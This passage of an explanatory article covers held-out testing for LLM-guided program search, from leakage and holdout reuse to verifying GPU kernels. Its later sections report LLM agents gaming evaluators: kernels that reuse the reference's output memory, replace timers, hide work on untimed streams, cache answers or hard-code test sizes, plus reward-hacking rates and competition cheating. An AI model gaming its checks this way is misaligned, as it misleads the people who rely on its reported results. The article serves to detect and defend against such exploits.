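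According to a companion page, Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve*, the evaluator sends AlphaEvolve the overall score, the individual scores and penalties, and text such as logs and failure details, which go into later prompts. The two pages are not quite consistent about logs, because the first describes failure logs as information that AlphaEvolve does not use as a search signal. It is safest to assume that anything the evaluator returns can reach the LLM. If a log includes a question that one candidate got wrong, a later candidate may contain the answer.

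In a study by Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, a "held-out" score supplies most of the fitness score. The candidates are rules for shrinking the KV cache, the memory in which a language model stores intermediate results for each part of a long prompt. Each candidate first runs on 2% of RULER, a benchmark of long-context tasks. If it scores at least 45, it goes on to a larger sample, which Poudel and colleagues call a held-out evaluation. The fitness score is 0.25·S₁ + 0.75·S₂, where S₁ and S₂ are the scores on the first and second samples. (The paper gives the size of the second sample as 5% of RULER in one place and 10% in another.)

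The headline results use all of RULER. If that includes the search samples, they make up at most about 12% of it, so even 20 points of inflation on those cases would add only 2.4 points to the full score. At the highest compression, the reported lead over the best existing method was between 5.6 and 15.4 points, so overlap cannot explain it. However, the rest of RULER contains the same kinds of task as the search samples. On a different benchmark, LongBench-v2, the evolved rule scored 0.187, below an existing method's 0.264.

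Dubey and colleagues' system runs for 25 generations and saves the program with the best holdout accuracy, which makes the holdout set a selection set. Holdout scores don't affect which programs become parents, because the system chooses parents by training accuracy and shows the LLM only failures on training questions. For the one model and benchmark whose split they report, the holdout set has 26 scored questions, so each question is worth 3.8 points. If 25 candidates were equally good and the error variance were 0.1 per question, the best holdout score would be about 12 points too high.

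The paper describes no third set. Its final accuracies cover each benchmark's full set of descriptive questions, including those used for training and selection. The largest gain, from 0.5% to 55.7%, is far too big to be a selection effect. The starting program often put its answers inside long sentences, which the exact-match grading marked wrong, while the evolved program returned short answers. The paper does not explain why the same starting program scored 38.3% in the 128-question comparison. The smallest gains, 2.3 and 2.6 points, could be due to selection.

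### Leakage through the people running the search

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to look for better probe designs. They typically built an evaluator, did a small run and looked at held-out metrics. They then worked out why those metrics lagged behind the optimised ones and started a larger run. This workflow lets held-out results influence the next run, even if AlphaEvolve never receives them.

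The workflow is good engineering. For instance, Kramár and colleagues found that part of an early improvement came from lucky random seeds, so they had the evaluator train each probe with several seeds to reduce this noise. But once metrics on held-out data have guided such repairs, that data has become development data, and a claim about the final probe needs other data. The description of the workflow does not make clear whether these metrics came from the test sets used for the paper's main results.

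In the main run, AlphaEvolve scored about 2,500 designs on validation error. Kramár and colleagues then tested two of the best, one from early in the run and one from the end. The weighted test error was 3.53% for the starting design, 2.87% for the early one and 2.53% for the late one. Test error therefore improved, but by less than they had expected from the validation scores.

After seeing the test results, they later chose one of their hand-designed probes for further experiments. Its test error was 2.64%. A similar probe had an error of 2.50%, but they did not choose it because that estimate was much less certain. This used the test set for selection, though it probably added little bias because they did not simply take the lowest error.

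The operators' changes can matter more than the search. Poudel and colleagues ran five rounds of evolution. After the fourth, they compared their rule with existing methods and found it about 40 points behind when the model had to discard 83% of its cache. They switched the search to that compression level, reviewed 17 possible input signals from the literature and wrote a new starting rule. This rule scored about 91.2 on RULER before the fifth round began, and evolution added only 0.2. A log of the fifth round's candidates would therefore miss most of the influence of benchmark results on the final rule.

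### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed that reusing a holdout set can make its accuracy estimate badly wrong. The experiment used 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random features and a random yes/no label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the features whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets. It then classified cases by a vote of the 500 kept features with the strongest training correlations. Accuracy was over 63% on both the training and holdout sets, but about 50% on fresh data. Although the analyst had used the holdout set only to check individual features, checking all 10,000 was enough to inflate the holdout accuracy.

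Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that stands between the analyst and the holdout set:

1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a candidate's success rate, and Thresholdout computes its average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the averages differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
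3. Otherwise it returns the holdout average with noise added, and deducts one from a budget B.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise makes the answers depend very little on any single holdout case, a property called differential privacy. An analyst who sees only these answers is unlikely to fit a candidate to particular cases. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a tolerance τ of the truth until the analyst has overfitted B times. The number of holdout cases required grows only logarithmically with the number of questions, but it also grows with B.

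The proof's constants make the guarantee impractical for most teams. For 1,000 questions, B = 10, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 69 million holdout cases. A team that needed only ten measurements could get the same tolerance and confidence from ten fresh sets of about 1,200 cases each. In their experiment, Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings than the proof requires. With 10,000 holdout cases, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%, and when they made 20 features informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier. These results are encouraging, but they come from simulated data with one kind of analyst.

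### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a mechanism for machine-learning competitions such as those on Kaggle. Participants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard, while a separate private test set determines the final ranking. The mechanism shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so the participant learns little from small changes in score.

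Suppose a participant submits many random guesses for a set of hidden yes/no labels, keeps those that score above 50% and submits their majority vote. The vote adds up the small advantages that these guesses have over chance. Blum and Hardt simulated this attack, which the Ladder protects against, with 4,000 public labels and 8,000 private ones. The ordinary leaderboard score improved steadily with more submissions, but accuracy on the private labels stayed at about 50%. Under the Ladder, the public score had only a small bias.

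In the worst case, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of cases. The Ladder's error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the participant chooses the submissions. The proof counts the possible histories, each consisting of when the best score improved and what the new scores were. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so if each improvement must be at least 0.05, there can be only about 20. The guarantee covers the best score so far, not every submission's score. Guaranteeing an error within 10 points after 1,000 submissions requires tens of thousands of cases.

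A version without a fixed margin requires the new score to beat the old one by one standard error of the paired difference. Blum and Hardt describe this test as mainly heuristic because it ignores the participant's earlier looks at the test set. Participants with several accounts weaken the protection, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test cases sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Search runs that share a test set but receive separate scores pose a similar problem.

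### How much harm reuse has done in practice

Worst-case results assume an analyst who extracts as much information as possible from every score. Real participants seem to overfit much less. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 3,600 public and 8,400 private cases. They found little overfitting, and the leading submissions did slightly worse on the public cases than on the private ones. They suggest that analysts who only check whether a new submission clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder.

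Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models kept nearly the same order, and improvements on the old test sets corresponded to even larger improvements on the new ones. This suggests that years of reuse did not cause the drop, because overfitting from reuse should have erased most of the newest models' advantage.

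Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later traced much of the ImageNet drop to how Recht and colleagues had chosen the new images (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020). Recht and colleagues matched new images to old ones by how often people agreed with the label, but they estimated that rate from a limited number of answers per image. Some images looked clear enough partly because of luck in those answers and were harder than they seemed, which is another form of the winner's curse. After correction for this bias, about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

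These results are reassuring for people who occasionally use a large test set, but they carry over poorly to automated search. The photo competition had about nine submissions per team, compared with 2,500 designs in the AlphaEvolve run for probes. A search can also act on every small rise in the score. The size of the set matters too, as Hu and Tang's runs with 16 and 256 search items showed.

### What to do after a failed test

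If the candidate fails, the team keeps the current version, as the written rule requires. Testing the runner-up on the same cases counts as a second look. So does adding cases and testing again, unless the plan allowed for it. If a team checks the result at five equally spaced points as cases accumulate, each time at the 5% level, the chance of finding a difference where none exists rises to about 14%. If the test itself was faulty, for example because a full disk crashed half the runs, the team can repair it and rerun both versions, as long as it records the repair and would have made the same repair after a good result.

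The team then has to choose between learning from the failed cases and keeping them as a test. Reading them may show exactly what went wrong, and the team can add them to the next search set, but the next candidate will need a new final test set. Reading them is the better choice when new cases are easy to collect, as with next week's job records.

When each case requires a laboratory measurement or an expert's judgment, it can be better to plan to use the same test set several times. Suppose the team allows itself up to five tests, learns only "pass" or "fail" each time and stops at the first pass. Before each new test, the team has learned from the test set only that every earlier candidate failed, so its next candidate cannot depend on which cases the earlier ones failed. An ordinary Bonferroni correction is therefore valid, and testing each candidate at the 1% level keeps the total chance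 of a false acceptance below 5%. This is a simple version of an argument by Dwork and colleagues, in which short answers limit the number of possible histories of test results.

With q = 0.10 and a true gain of 3 points, the five-look plan needs about 1,290 cases for 80% power at each look, compared with 860 for a single look at the 5% level. Five fresh sets, each tested at the 1% level, would need about 6,400 cases in total. The calculation no longer holds if anyone on the team sees the exact score or the list of failed cases before the next attempt.

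## Testing the finalists on held-out cases

With the cases divided and the acceptance rule written down, the team can let the search run. When it stops, the finalists go through these steps:

1. The team freezes each finalist by saving its exact code, settings and software versions. A finalist that someone edits later counts as a new candidate.
2. It runs the finalists and the baseline on the same selection cases.
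3. It picks the version with the highest score. If that is the baseline, the team keeps it and the test ends there.
4. Otherwise it runs the chosen finalist and the baseline once on the final test set.
5. It reports the gain with its uncertainty and applies the acceptance rule.

Suppose the chosen finalist wins 61 of 860 final cases, loses 31 and ties on the rest. The gain is 30/860, or 3.5 percentage points, and its paired standard error is 1.1 points. The 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 5.7 points, so the finalist passes a rule that requires the interval to lie above zero.

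Beating the baseline on the selection set is weak evidence by itself. If five finalists are all as good as the baseline, each of the six versions is equally likely to come first, so at least one finalist will beat the baseline five times out of six. The final test rejects nearly all such candidates, because a candidate with no real gain has only a 2.5% chance of an interval above zero.

### How many finalists to carry

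The search score ranks candidates too roughly for the team to rely on the top one. Take the earlier example of 100 candidates with a quality spread of 2 points, scored on 64 cases. The top scorer is on average 2.3 points better than the average candidate, and the fifth is 1.5 points better. Either could easily be 2 points better or worse than that. Retesting several of them on 300 selection cases gives roughly these results:

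| Finalists | Real lead of the chosen one (points) | Runs on selection cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 3,000 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 6,000 |

Most of the benefit comes from retesting the first five finalists. Retesting all 100 candidates would take 30,000 runs and improve the result almost not at all compared with retesting 20. A team with a larger search set needs fewer finalists.

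These figures assume that the candidates are unrelated. In a real search, the five highest scores may belong to near-copies of one program, which will tend to fail on the same new cases. Taking the best candidate from each of several lines of descent gives a more varied group to compare on the selection set.

### Ranking and selection

Operations researchers have studied this problem in simulation, where an automated search might compare hundreds of factory layouts whose simulated output varies from run to run. *Using Ranking and Selection to “Clean Up” after Simulation Optimization* (Boesel, Nelson and Kim, 2003) presents procedures to run after such a search. The procedures return the best system the search visited, or one nearly as good, with a probability the user sets in advance.

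The procedures first screen the systems using only the results that the search has already collected. They drop any system whose score is so far below the top that noise is unlikely to explain the gap. The user then sets δ, the smallest difference worth detecting, and the procedures run enough new simulations of the remaining systems to detect it before picking the one with the best result.

*Selecting the Best System* (Kim and Nelson, 2003) is a tutorial on methods with this kind of guarantee. The usual guarantee is that if the best system leads every other by at least δ, the method picks it with at least a set probability, such as 95%. If several systems are within δ of the best, most methods will return one of those.

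To calculate how many selection cases are needed to compare five finalists and a baseline, suppose one finalist is 3 points better than the other four and the baseline, and any two of the six versions get different results on 10% of cases.

1. The best finalist has to win five comparisons. If each goes wrong at most 1% of the time, the total chance of a wrong choice is at most 5%.
2. A comparison goes wrong 1% of the time when the true lead is 2.33 standard errors.
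3. The number of cases is therefore 2.33²·(0.10 − 0.03²)/0.03², or about 600.

With 300 cases, the probability of picking the best finalist would be about 83% if the other five were as good as one another and the errors were independent.

Screening candidates by their search scores requires no new evaluations, but it may remove very few. With 100 candidates, 64 search cases and a 2.5% risk of dropping the best one, screening can remove only candidates that score more than about 19 points below the top, which is about three of them. With 1,024 search cases, the cutoff is about 5 points, and 37 candidates remain.

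The guarantee for screening also assumes that chance affects each system's score independently. This is usually false in an LLM-driven search, because the candidates are related. The retest avoids this problem if its selection cases were not used in the search, but its guarantee covers only the choice of winner, not the winner's score.

A team can also skip the selection set, run the final test on all five finalists and adopt one that passes. This needs the same Bonferroni correction as five successive tests. The factor in the sample-size formula rises from 7.85 to (2.58 + 0.84)² = 11.7, so detecting a 3-point gain again takes about 1,290 cases instead of 860. That is fewer than the 1,460 cases needed for a 600-case selection set and an 860-case final test, but it takes 7,740 runs instead of 5,320. This option therefore suits teams that have few cases but can easily do more runs.

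### Does a separate selection set help?

*LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* tested this. A constraint model describes a problem, such as a timetable, as variables and rules that a solver program uses to look for a solution. Two correct models of the same problem can take very different times to solve. In the study, an LLM rewrote a baseline model 100 times per run, trying to make it faster to solve.

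The researchers compared ten search configurations on eight problems, running each configuration three times per problem, for 240 runs in total. Each problem had 8 instances for the search, 8 for selection and 16 for the final test. They sorted instances into eight levels of difficulty and drew equally from each level, so the three sets were similarly hard.

The system saved each valid rewrite that beat all earlier ones on the search instances, so the number of finalists depended on how often this happened. After the run, it timed every saved rewrite and the baseline on the selection instances, counting a timeout as twice the time limit, and returned the fastest.

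For all ten configurations, the returned model had a higher average speedup on the test instances than the last record-holder from the search. The ten results are not independent, because every configuration worked on the same eight problems. The returned model was also chosen on new instances and with the option of returning to the baseline, and at least some of the benefit came from that option. On the covering-array problem, for example, the search instances were small, and many rewrites timed out on the larger selection instances.

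The baseline won the selection in 67 of the 240 runs. Each of the other 173 runs returned a rewritten model that had beaten the baseline on the eight new instances used for selection. Of these models, 144 were also faster than the baseline on the test instances, and 29 (17%) were not. In one configuration, the three models returned for covering arrays ran on average at less than half the baseline's speed on the test.

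The study also shows a good way to report uncertainty in speedups. Runs on the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so the researchers computed their intervals by resampling whole problems. The best configuration had an average speedup of 2.26 times, with a 95% interval from 1.44 to 3.65. When they left out one problem at a time, the average ranged from 1.93 to 2.54. Much of the configuration's lead came from covering arrays, where one run found a model 250.7 times faster.

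An older case comes from MLE-bench, a benchmark in which machine-learning agents enter past Kaggle competitions. In an experiment cited in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), Toledo and colleagues (2025) chose each agent's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score. The share of runs that won a medal rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. No real team could choose this way, and the figure overstates what better selection could achieve, because the same test scores determined both which submissions were chosen and which won medals.

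AIRA2, the newer agent, divides the labelled data into 80% for training, 10% for the search and 10% for the final choice. Earlier agents often reported their own scores, and random changes in how they split the data could make a worse solution score higher. AIRA2 uses the same split for every candidate and scores them in a separate container, with the labels hidden from the agent.

AIRA2's average percentile rank on the competition leaderboards was 81.5 after 24 hours and 83.1 after 72. The strongest earlier system reached 72.7. AIRA2 also had parallel computing and more flexible agents, so its lead over other systems is weak evidence about the effect of the data split. Its continued improvement with longer search is more relevant, since the results of earlier agents had levelled off or declined. After removing components one at a time, Hambardzumyan and colleagues concluded that noisy evaluation,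 not memorised data, had caused most of the apparent overfitting in earlier work.

This fits the starting point of *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which examines why the gap between validation and true performance stays small in ordinary machine-learning research when it could in principle be large. If noise is the main problem, scoring every finalist with the same cases and code may help as much as collecting new cases.

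### How often apparent gains vanish

A GPU kernel, a small program that does heavy computation on a graphics processor, has to work for many input sizes and settings, but a search usually times it on only a few. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three LLMs optimise kernels for 22 tasks on an Apple chip. Ten tasks came from *Metal-Sci* (2026), his earlier benchmark of scientific computing, and the other twelve were cryptographic.

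The LLM revised the current kernel in each of 10 to 15 rounds, and the loop kept a revision if it raised the score on the search configurations. Gallego then measured the final kernel on one configuration the search had never run. He counted a kernel as a win if it was at least 5% faster than the starting version on the search configurations. Of the 53 wins, 16 did not carry over to the new configuration.

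| Cause | Failures | Example | Search configurations | New configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning only for the settings in the search | 9 | Fast code for polynomials of degree 2 only | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Wrong results for other settings | 2 | An incorrect arithmetic constant | 36.5× | Wrong output |
| Method suited to the statistics of the search data | 3 | Fast only when the data are evenly spread | 6.87× | 1.02× |
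| No room for improvement in the new configuration | 2 | Starting kernel already near the hardware limit | 1.26× | 1.00× |

The kernels in the last row are not at fault, which leaves 14 real failures. However, three task descriptions had revealed the held-out configuration by mistake, and four kernels passed with code written specifically for it. Gallego reran those tasks with and without the disclosure. Without it, the code that had depended on the disclosure disappeared, and in one case speed on the held-out configuration fell from 2.31 times the starting speed to 0.68 times.

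If the 53 wins were independent, the 95% interval for the failure rate would be about 20 to 44%. The true uncertainty is larger because several wins share a task and Gallego ran each combination of task and model only once. When he repeated three combinations, one kernel again lost speed on the new configuration, but different special code caused the loss. One of the other original wins did not recur.

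Failures were more common in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper that covers thousands of runs with three models and five agent set-ups. The agents could see one set of evaluations, and the researchers kept another hidden. Scores rose on the visible set but not the hidden one in 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU kernels, and in 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems. The rate rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

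The paper labels all these cases reward hacking, but luck, overfitting and a lack of room for improvement can produce the same pattern. Its rates also cover optimisations in general, whereas Gallego's 30% covers only wins, so the two are not directly comparable. The trend over steps is more informative because it suggests that a longer search needs a stricter final check. Asking the agent to criticise its own work lowered the rate on KernelBench by 17 to 19 points in some set-ups, but had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench. In another re-evaluation of KernelBench, cited by *CompoundingKernel* (2026), stricter testing cut the best model's speed from 1.43 times the reference to 0.88 times, making it slower than the reference.

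Larger programs can also fail when parts that work separately do not work together. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, while the hidden tests combined them, for example in a single database query that joined two tables, grouped the rows and filtered the groups. The written specification required these combinations, and a reference program passed both sets of tests.

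Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but Claude Code, one of the three agents, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones. The gap grew with task size. Its 90th percentile rose about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the reference program's length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. More search did not remove the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

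Zhao and colleagues attribute the whole gap to reward hacking, but honest mistakes would also produce a gap, since a test that combines features has more ways to fail. If each feature independently works in 95% of new situations, a test that needs three of them will pass only about 86% of the time. Some agents did cheat, including one that stored the answers to the test inputs in a table instead of writing a real compiler. Whether the failures come from cheating or mistakes doesn't matter much for deciding whether to adopt the program.

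Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *AgentKernelArena*. They had coding agents work on 196 kernel tasks for AMD processors, then tested each kernel on eight new configurations. These included very small, very large and lopsided inputs, awkward sizes such as 37 and 4,003, and sizes from real workloads. They counted correctness only where the original code was correct, so that agents were not blamed for inputs it could not handle either.

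When the agents improved existing kernels, 90.9 to 100% of the kernels stayed correct, depending on the agent and the type of task. When they wrote new kernels from descriptions in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, the range was 59.7 to 90.3%. An existing kernel already handles the general case, so it stays correct unless the agent breaks something, whereas a new kernel may never have handled that case. The kernels that stayed correct mostly kept their speedups too. In Gallego's study, however, eight of the nine kernels tuned only for the search settings gave correct results in the new configuration but ran slower than the starting version. A held-out test for a kernel therefore has to check both correctness and speed.

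### Choosing cases that differ in the right way

New cases can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on them. The team can list what a candidate might rely on in the search set, then choose cases where that no longer holds.

| What the candidate may rely on | Held-out cases that would expose it |
|---|---|
| The sizes used in the search | Sizes between and beyond them, including awkward ones |
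| Features used one at a time | Combinations that the specification already requires |
| The usual distribution of the data | Inputs of the same size with skewed or clustered values |
| Past customers or workloads | Later weeks and new customers |

The new cases should also be hard to predict. Powers of two are easy for an LLM to predict because programmers often choose them for array sizes. Two of the specialised kernels in Gallego's study had separate code for sizes such as 256 and 1,024, and he caught them because his held-out sizes were based on 192 and 1,536. Settings from a short public list, such as the standard lengths of a cryptographic hash, make poor held-out cases even when nobody discloses them. One model wrote special code for an undisclosed standard length. A change in how the data are distributed is harder to predict, and no kernel in the study had special code for one.

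Forbidding shortcuts in the prompt does not replace held-out testing. The specification for the polynomial task prohibited building the test settings into the code as constants. The winning kernel met this rule by reading the degree at run time, but then switched to its fast code if the degree was 2.

Unusual cases help a team find failures, but measuring how much a candidate would help in normal use requires cases in the proportions that users produce. The benchmark in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), for example, draws 440 input shapes for 30 operations from records of a working computing cluster and weights the scores by importance. The final test set can include both kinds of case if the team scores them separately and states beforehand which score decides acceptance.

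The number of configurations matters as well as the number of runs. If a kernel fails on 20% of the configurations that users need, testing one chosen at random will miss the problem 80% of the time. Testing eight will miss it 17% of the time, and it takes 14 to bring the risk below 5%. Timing one configuration a thousand times gives a precise result for that configuration but does not reduce this risk. The team should also run the baseline on each new configuration in advance, to confirm that the baseline works and leaves room for improvement.

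### What a pass leaves open

Passing a held-out test is stronger evidence about average performance than about rare failures. If a candidate gives no wrong answers in n randomly chosen cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/n. For 860 cases that is 0.35%, so a system that handles a million requests a day could make about 3,500 errors daily. Where one wrong answer would be serious, the team needs a proof of correctness or a check on every output.

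Held-out tests cannot detect some errors. In the constraint-model study, the covering-array model ran 250.7 times faster because it searched only for solutions of a particular form. It found valid solutions to each of the 16 test instances. But other solvable instances may have no solution of that form, and the model would wrongly report them as impossible.

Held-out tests also miss faults in scoring code they share with the search, so a kernel that interferes with the timer will look fast at every size, including those the team kept secret.

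## Checking whether the candidate exploits the scoring code

Suppose a GPU kernel takes 12 milliseconds, but does 8 milliseconds of its work where the evaluator's timer cannot record it, so the evaluator reports 4 milliseconds. If the baseline also takes 12 milliseconds, the kernel appears three times faster on every input. Testing it on 1,000 new inputs instead of ten only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. To detect the error, the team has to score the kernel again with separately written code in a clean environment.

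### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI presented a search system that writes CUDA kernels, which run on Nvidia's GPUs. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how LLMs tried to translate 250 KernelBench operations from PyTorch into CUDA and then revised the working translations for speed. The translation worked for more than 91% of them. The evaluator compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's. The best kernel was reportedly at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks. The median speedup on those tasks was 1.52 times, and a few operations ran at least 50 times faster. Sakana also released more than 17,000 kernels, which it described as verified.

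The release let outsiders test the kernels, and users of the social network X soon reported problems. One kernel had a claimed speedup of about 150 times, but its output was wrong when a user ran it before the PyTorch reference instead of after it. Measured properly, it was about three times slower than PyTorch.

The fault arose because the evaluator released the memory holding PyTorch's correct answer before running the kernel, so the kernel's output array could be assigned the same memory. If the kernel filled in only part of that array, the rest still held the correct answer and the comparison succeeded. *Kevin* (2025), on training an LLM to write kernels, describes the same fault in KernelBench's own evaluator. New random inputs would not have revealed the fault, because PyTorch would have computed the right answer for each of them just before the kernel ran.

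By 24 February Sakana had apologised and said its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code and other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, notes that the company had already thrown out some early results because they reused PyTorch's output. Sakana therefore knew of this kind of exploit before publication but still missed further cases.

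*EvoEngineer* (2025) independently re-measured the released kernels for KernelBench's simplest tasks. The median speedup was 0.82 times, compared with Sakana's 1.13, and the number of tasks on which a kernel beat PyTorch fell from 63 to 22. Other changes in the measurement may explain some of the difference, since Sakana's scoring script was not public. The same researchers reran the search method with the exploit removed. Their kernels beat PyTorch on 49 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.10 over all tasks, so the method could find real improvements.

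Sakana published a revised benchmark, robust-kbench, in September 2025. It tests each kernel with several input settings and starting states, and measures running time in more than one way. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of their system on 200 of the original KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but only 1.49 times after they excluded tasks with known loopholes. Some of the false speedups were between 50 and 120 times, and a few of those can dominate an average. For example, four false speedups of 80 times among 200 tasks add 1.6 to the mean.

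### Scoring the finalist with separate code

A second evaluator is most useful when its author works from the task description and does not copy the first evaluator. For a kernel, the procedure might be:

1. Freeze the kernel, then generate new random inputs.
2. Run the kernel in a new process that has access to the inputs but not to any expected answers.
3. Save the output and end the process.
4. Compute the expected answers in another process, preferably with slow, simple code in higher precision.
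5. Time the kernel separately, stopping the clock only when the whole GPU has finished its work.
6. Put the baseline through the same steps.

The team can test the new evaluator with deliberately bad kernels, such as one that returns only zeros, one that repeats its previous answer, and one that leaves half of its output unwritten. If the evaluator accepts any of them, it needs to be fixed before it scores the finalist. If the two evaluators disagree about a finalist, the team has to find out why, because the new one could be wrong.

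Separate code does not help if the task itself is faulty. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, removed 43 KernelBench tasks when it reused the benchmark. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists the reasons. Some tasks reduce to a constant, such as the mean of a softmax. The softmax function turns N numbers into N positive shares that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/N. A kernel that returns 1/N without reading its input is correct on every input, and any sound evaluator will confirm both the answer and the enormous speedup. Other tasks had outputs close to zero. If every correct answer is below 0.01 and the evaluator tolerates errors of 0.01, a kernel that returns zeros will pass. Version 0.1 repaired or replaced the tasks that its developers considered faulty, and added more varied random inputs.

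### What each check catches

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another benchmark of GPU kernels, gives an idea of how common the different exploits are. Its checks flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total:

- 259 computed in lower precision than the task required and converted the result back.
- 134 replaced the timing functions.
- 100 moved work to a stream, a queue of GPU work, that the timer did not cover.
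- 67 stored correct results during the correctness check and returned them during timing.
- The other 29 used rarer methods.

Five checks cover most of these exploits.

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the candidate before the reference | Output left over from the reference | Answers stored during the candidate's own earlier runs |
| Fill the output memory with invalid values before each run | Any part of the output that the candidate does not write | Wrong values that the candidate does write |
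| Repeat the run on the same input and compare every bit | Reads from stray memory, and errors that depend on timing | Errors that are the same every time |
| Compare the time with the hardware's physical limit | Skipped work and false timings, if the speed is impossible | False speedups that stay within the limit |
| Read the code | Replaced timers, hard-coded answers, calls to existing libraries | Faults that depend on how the evaluator behaves |

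*Kevin* changed the order of execution. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes an alternative, keeping the reference output in memory until the comparison is over so that the candidate's output cannot occupy the same memory. Inputs also need to change between timed runs. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), the benchmark passed the same arrays to the kernel repeatedly, and an LLM agent added a cache that returned the stored output for those arrays. The researchers responded by adding rules to every agent's prompt. New arrays for each run would defeat such a cache even if the agent ignored the rules.

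Wafer, a company that works with LLM-written kernels, added the repeat-run check after a kernel tried to use more fast on-chip memory than was available. The kernel read whatever was at the overflowed address, and this changed from run to run. A comparison that tolerates small errors can miss such changes, but a bit-by-bit comparison should reveal them. The check can also raise false alarms, because some sound kernels add numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the sum depend slightly on that order.

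The physical limit takes only a little arithmetic. A kernel cannot finish faster than the chip can do the required calculations, or faster than it can move the required data:

minimum time = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes / peak bytes per second)

The Stanford lab's example is multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an Nvidia H100. This requires 2·4,096³ ≈ 137 billion operations, which take about 0.14 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate of about 990 trillion operations per second. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 100 million bytes, which takes at least 0.03 milliseconds. Any measured time below 0.14 milliseconds is therefore false.

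The limit has to reflect the work that the task requires, which may be much less than the reference does. For example, Sakana claimed a speedup of about 57 times for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, and a gain of that size could be genuine. The task only requires scaling the rows of the other matrix, which takes N² operations for N × N matrices, while a reference that builds the full diagonal matrix and multiplies in the ordinary way needs about N³. The limit can also miss smaller false speedups, such as one of up to two times in the H100 example if the baseline took 0.28 milliseconds.

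Timing exploits can be hard to notice. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports an 18-fold speedup that came entirely from work on extra streams, and says that finding such cases often requires careful human inspection. The Stanford lab likewise recommends reading any high-scoring kernel, even after the automatic checks. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used an automated review to do this for Sakana's archive. For each of 59 problems, the review started with the fastest kernel that had passed as correct. If the kernel contained an exploit or only called PyTorch, the review rejected it and moved to the next fastest.

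KernelGuard combines several of these checks for public kernel-writing competitions, where entrants can read the evaluation code. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, describes a system of fixed rules written by experts, physical limits, and an LLM judge that can use tools. When the judge reports a new exploit with high confidence, the finding becomes a fixed rule, which takes less compute to run and is easier to audit. In three competitions for AMD processors, the share of submissions with detected exploits fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) to 0.37% (152 of 40,998) after KernelGuard came into use. This is a before-and-after comparison, so changes in the entrants or their methods may explain part of the fall. Both figures also leave out undetected exploits.

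Publishing the detection rules helps others audit them but also shows entrants how to avoid being caught. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend processors, publishes the principles of its defences but keeps the exact triggers private.

### Exploits that pass the tests

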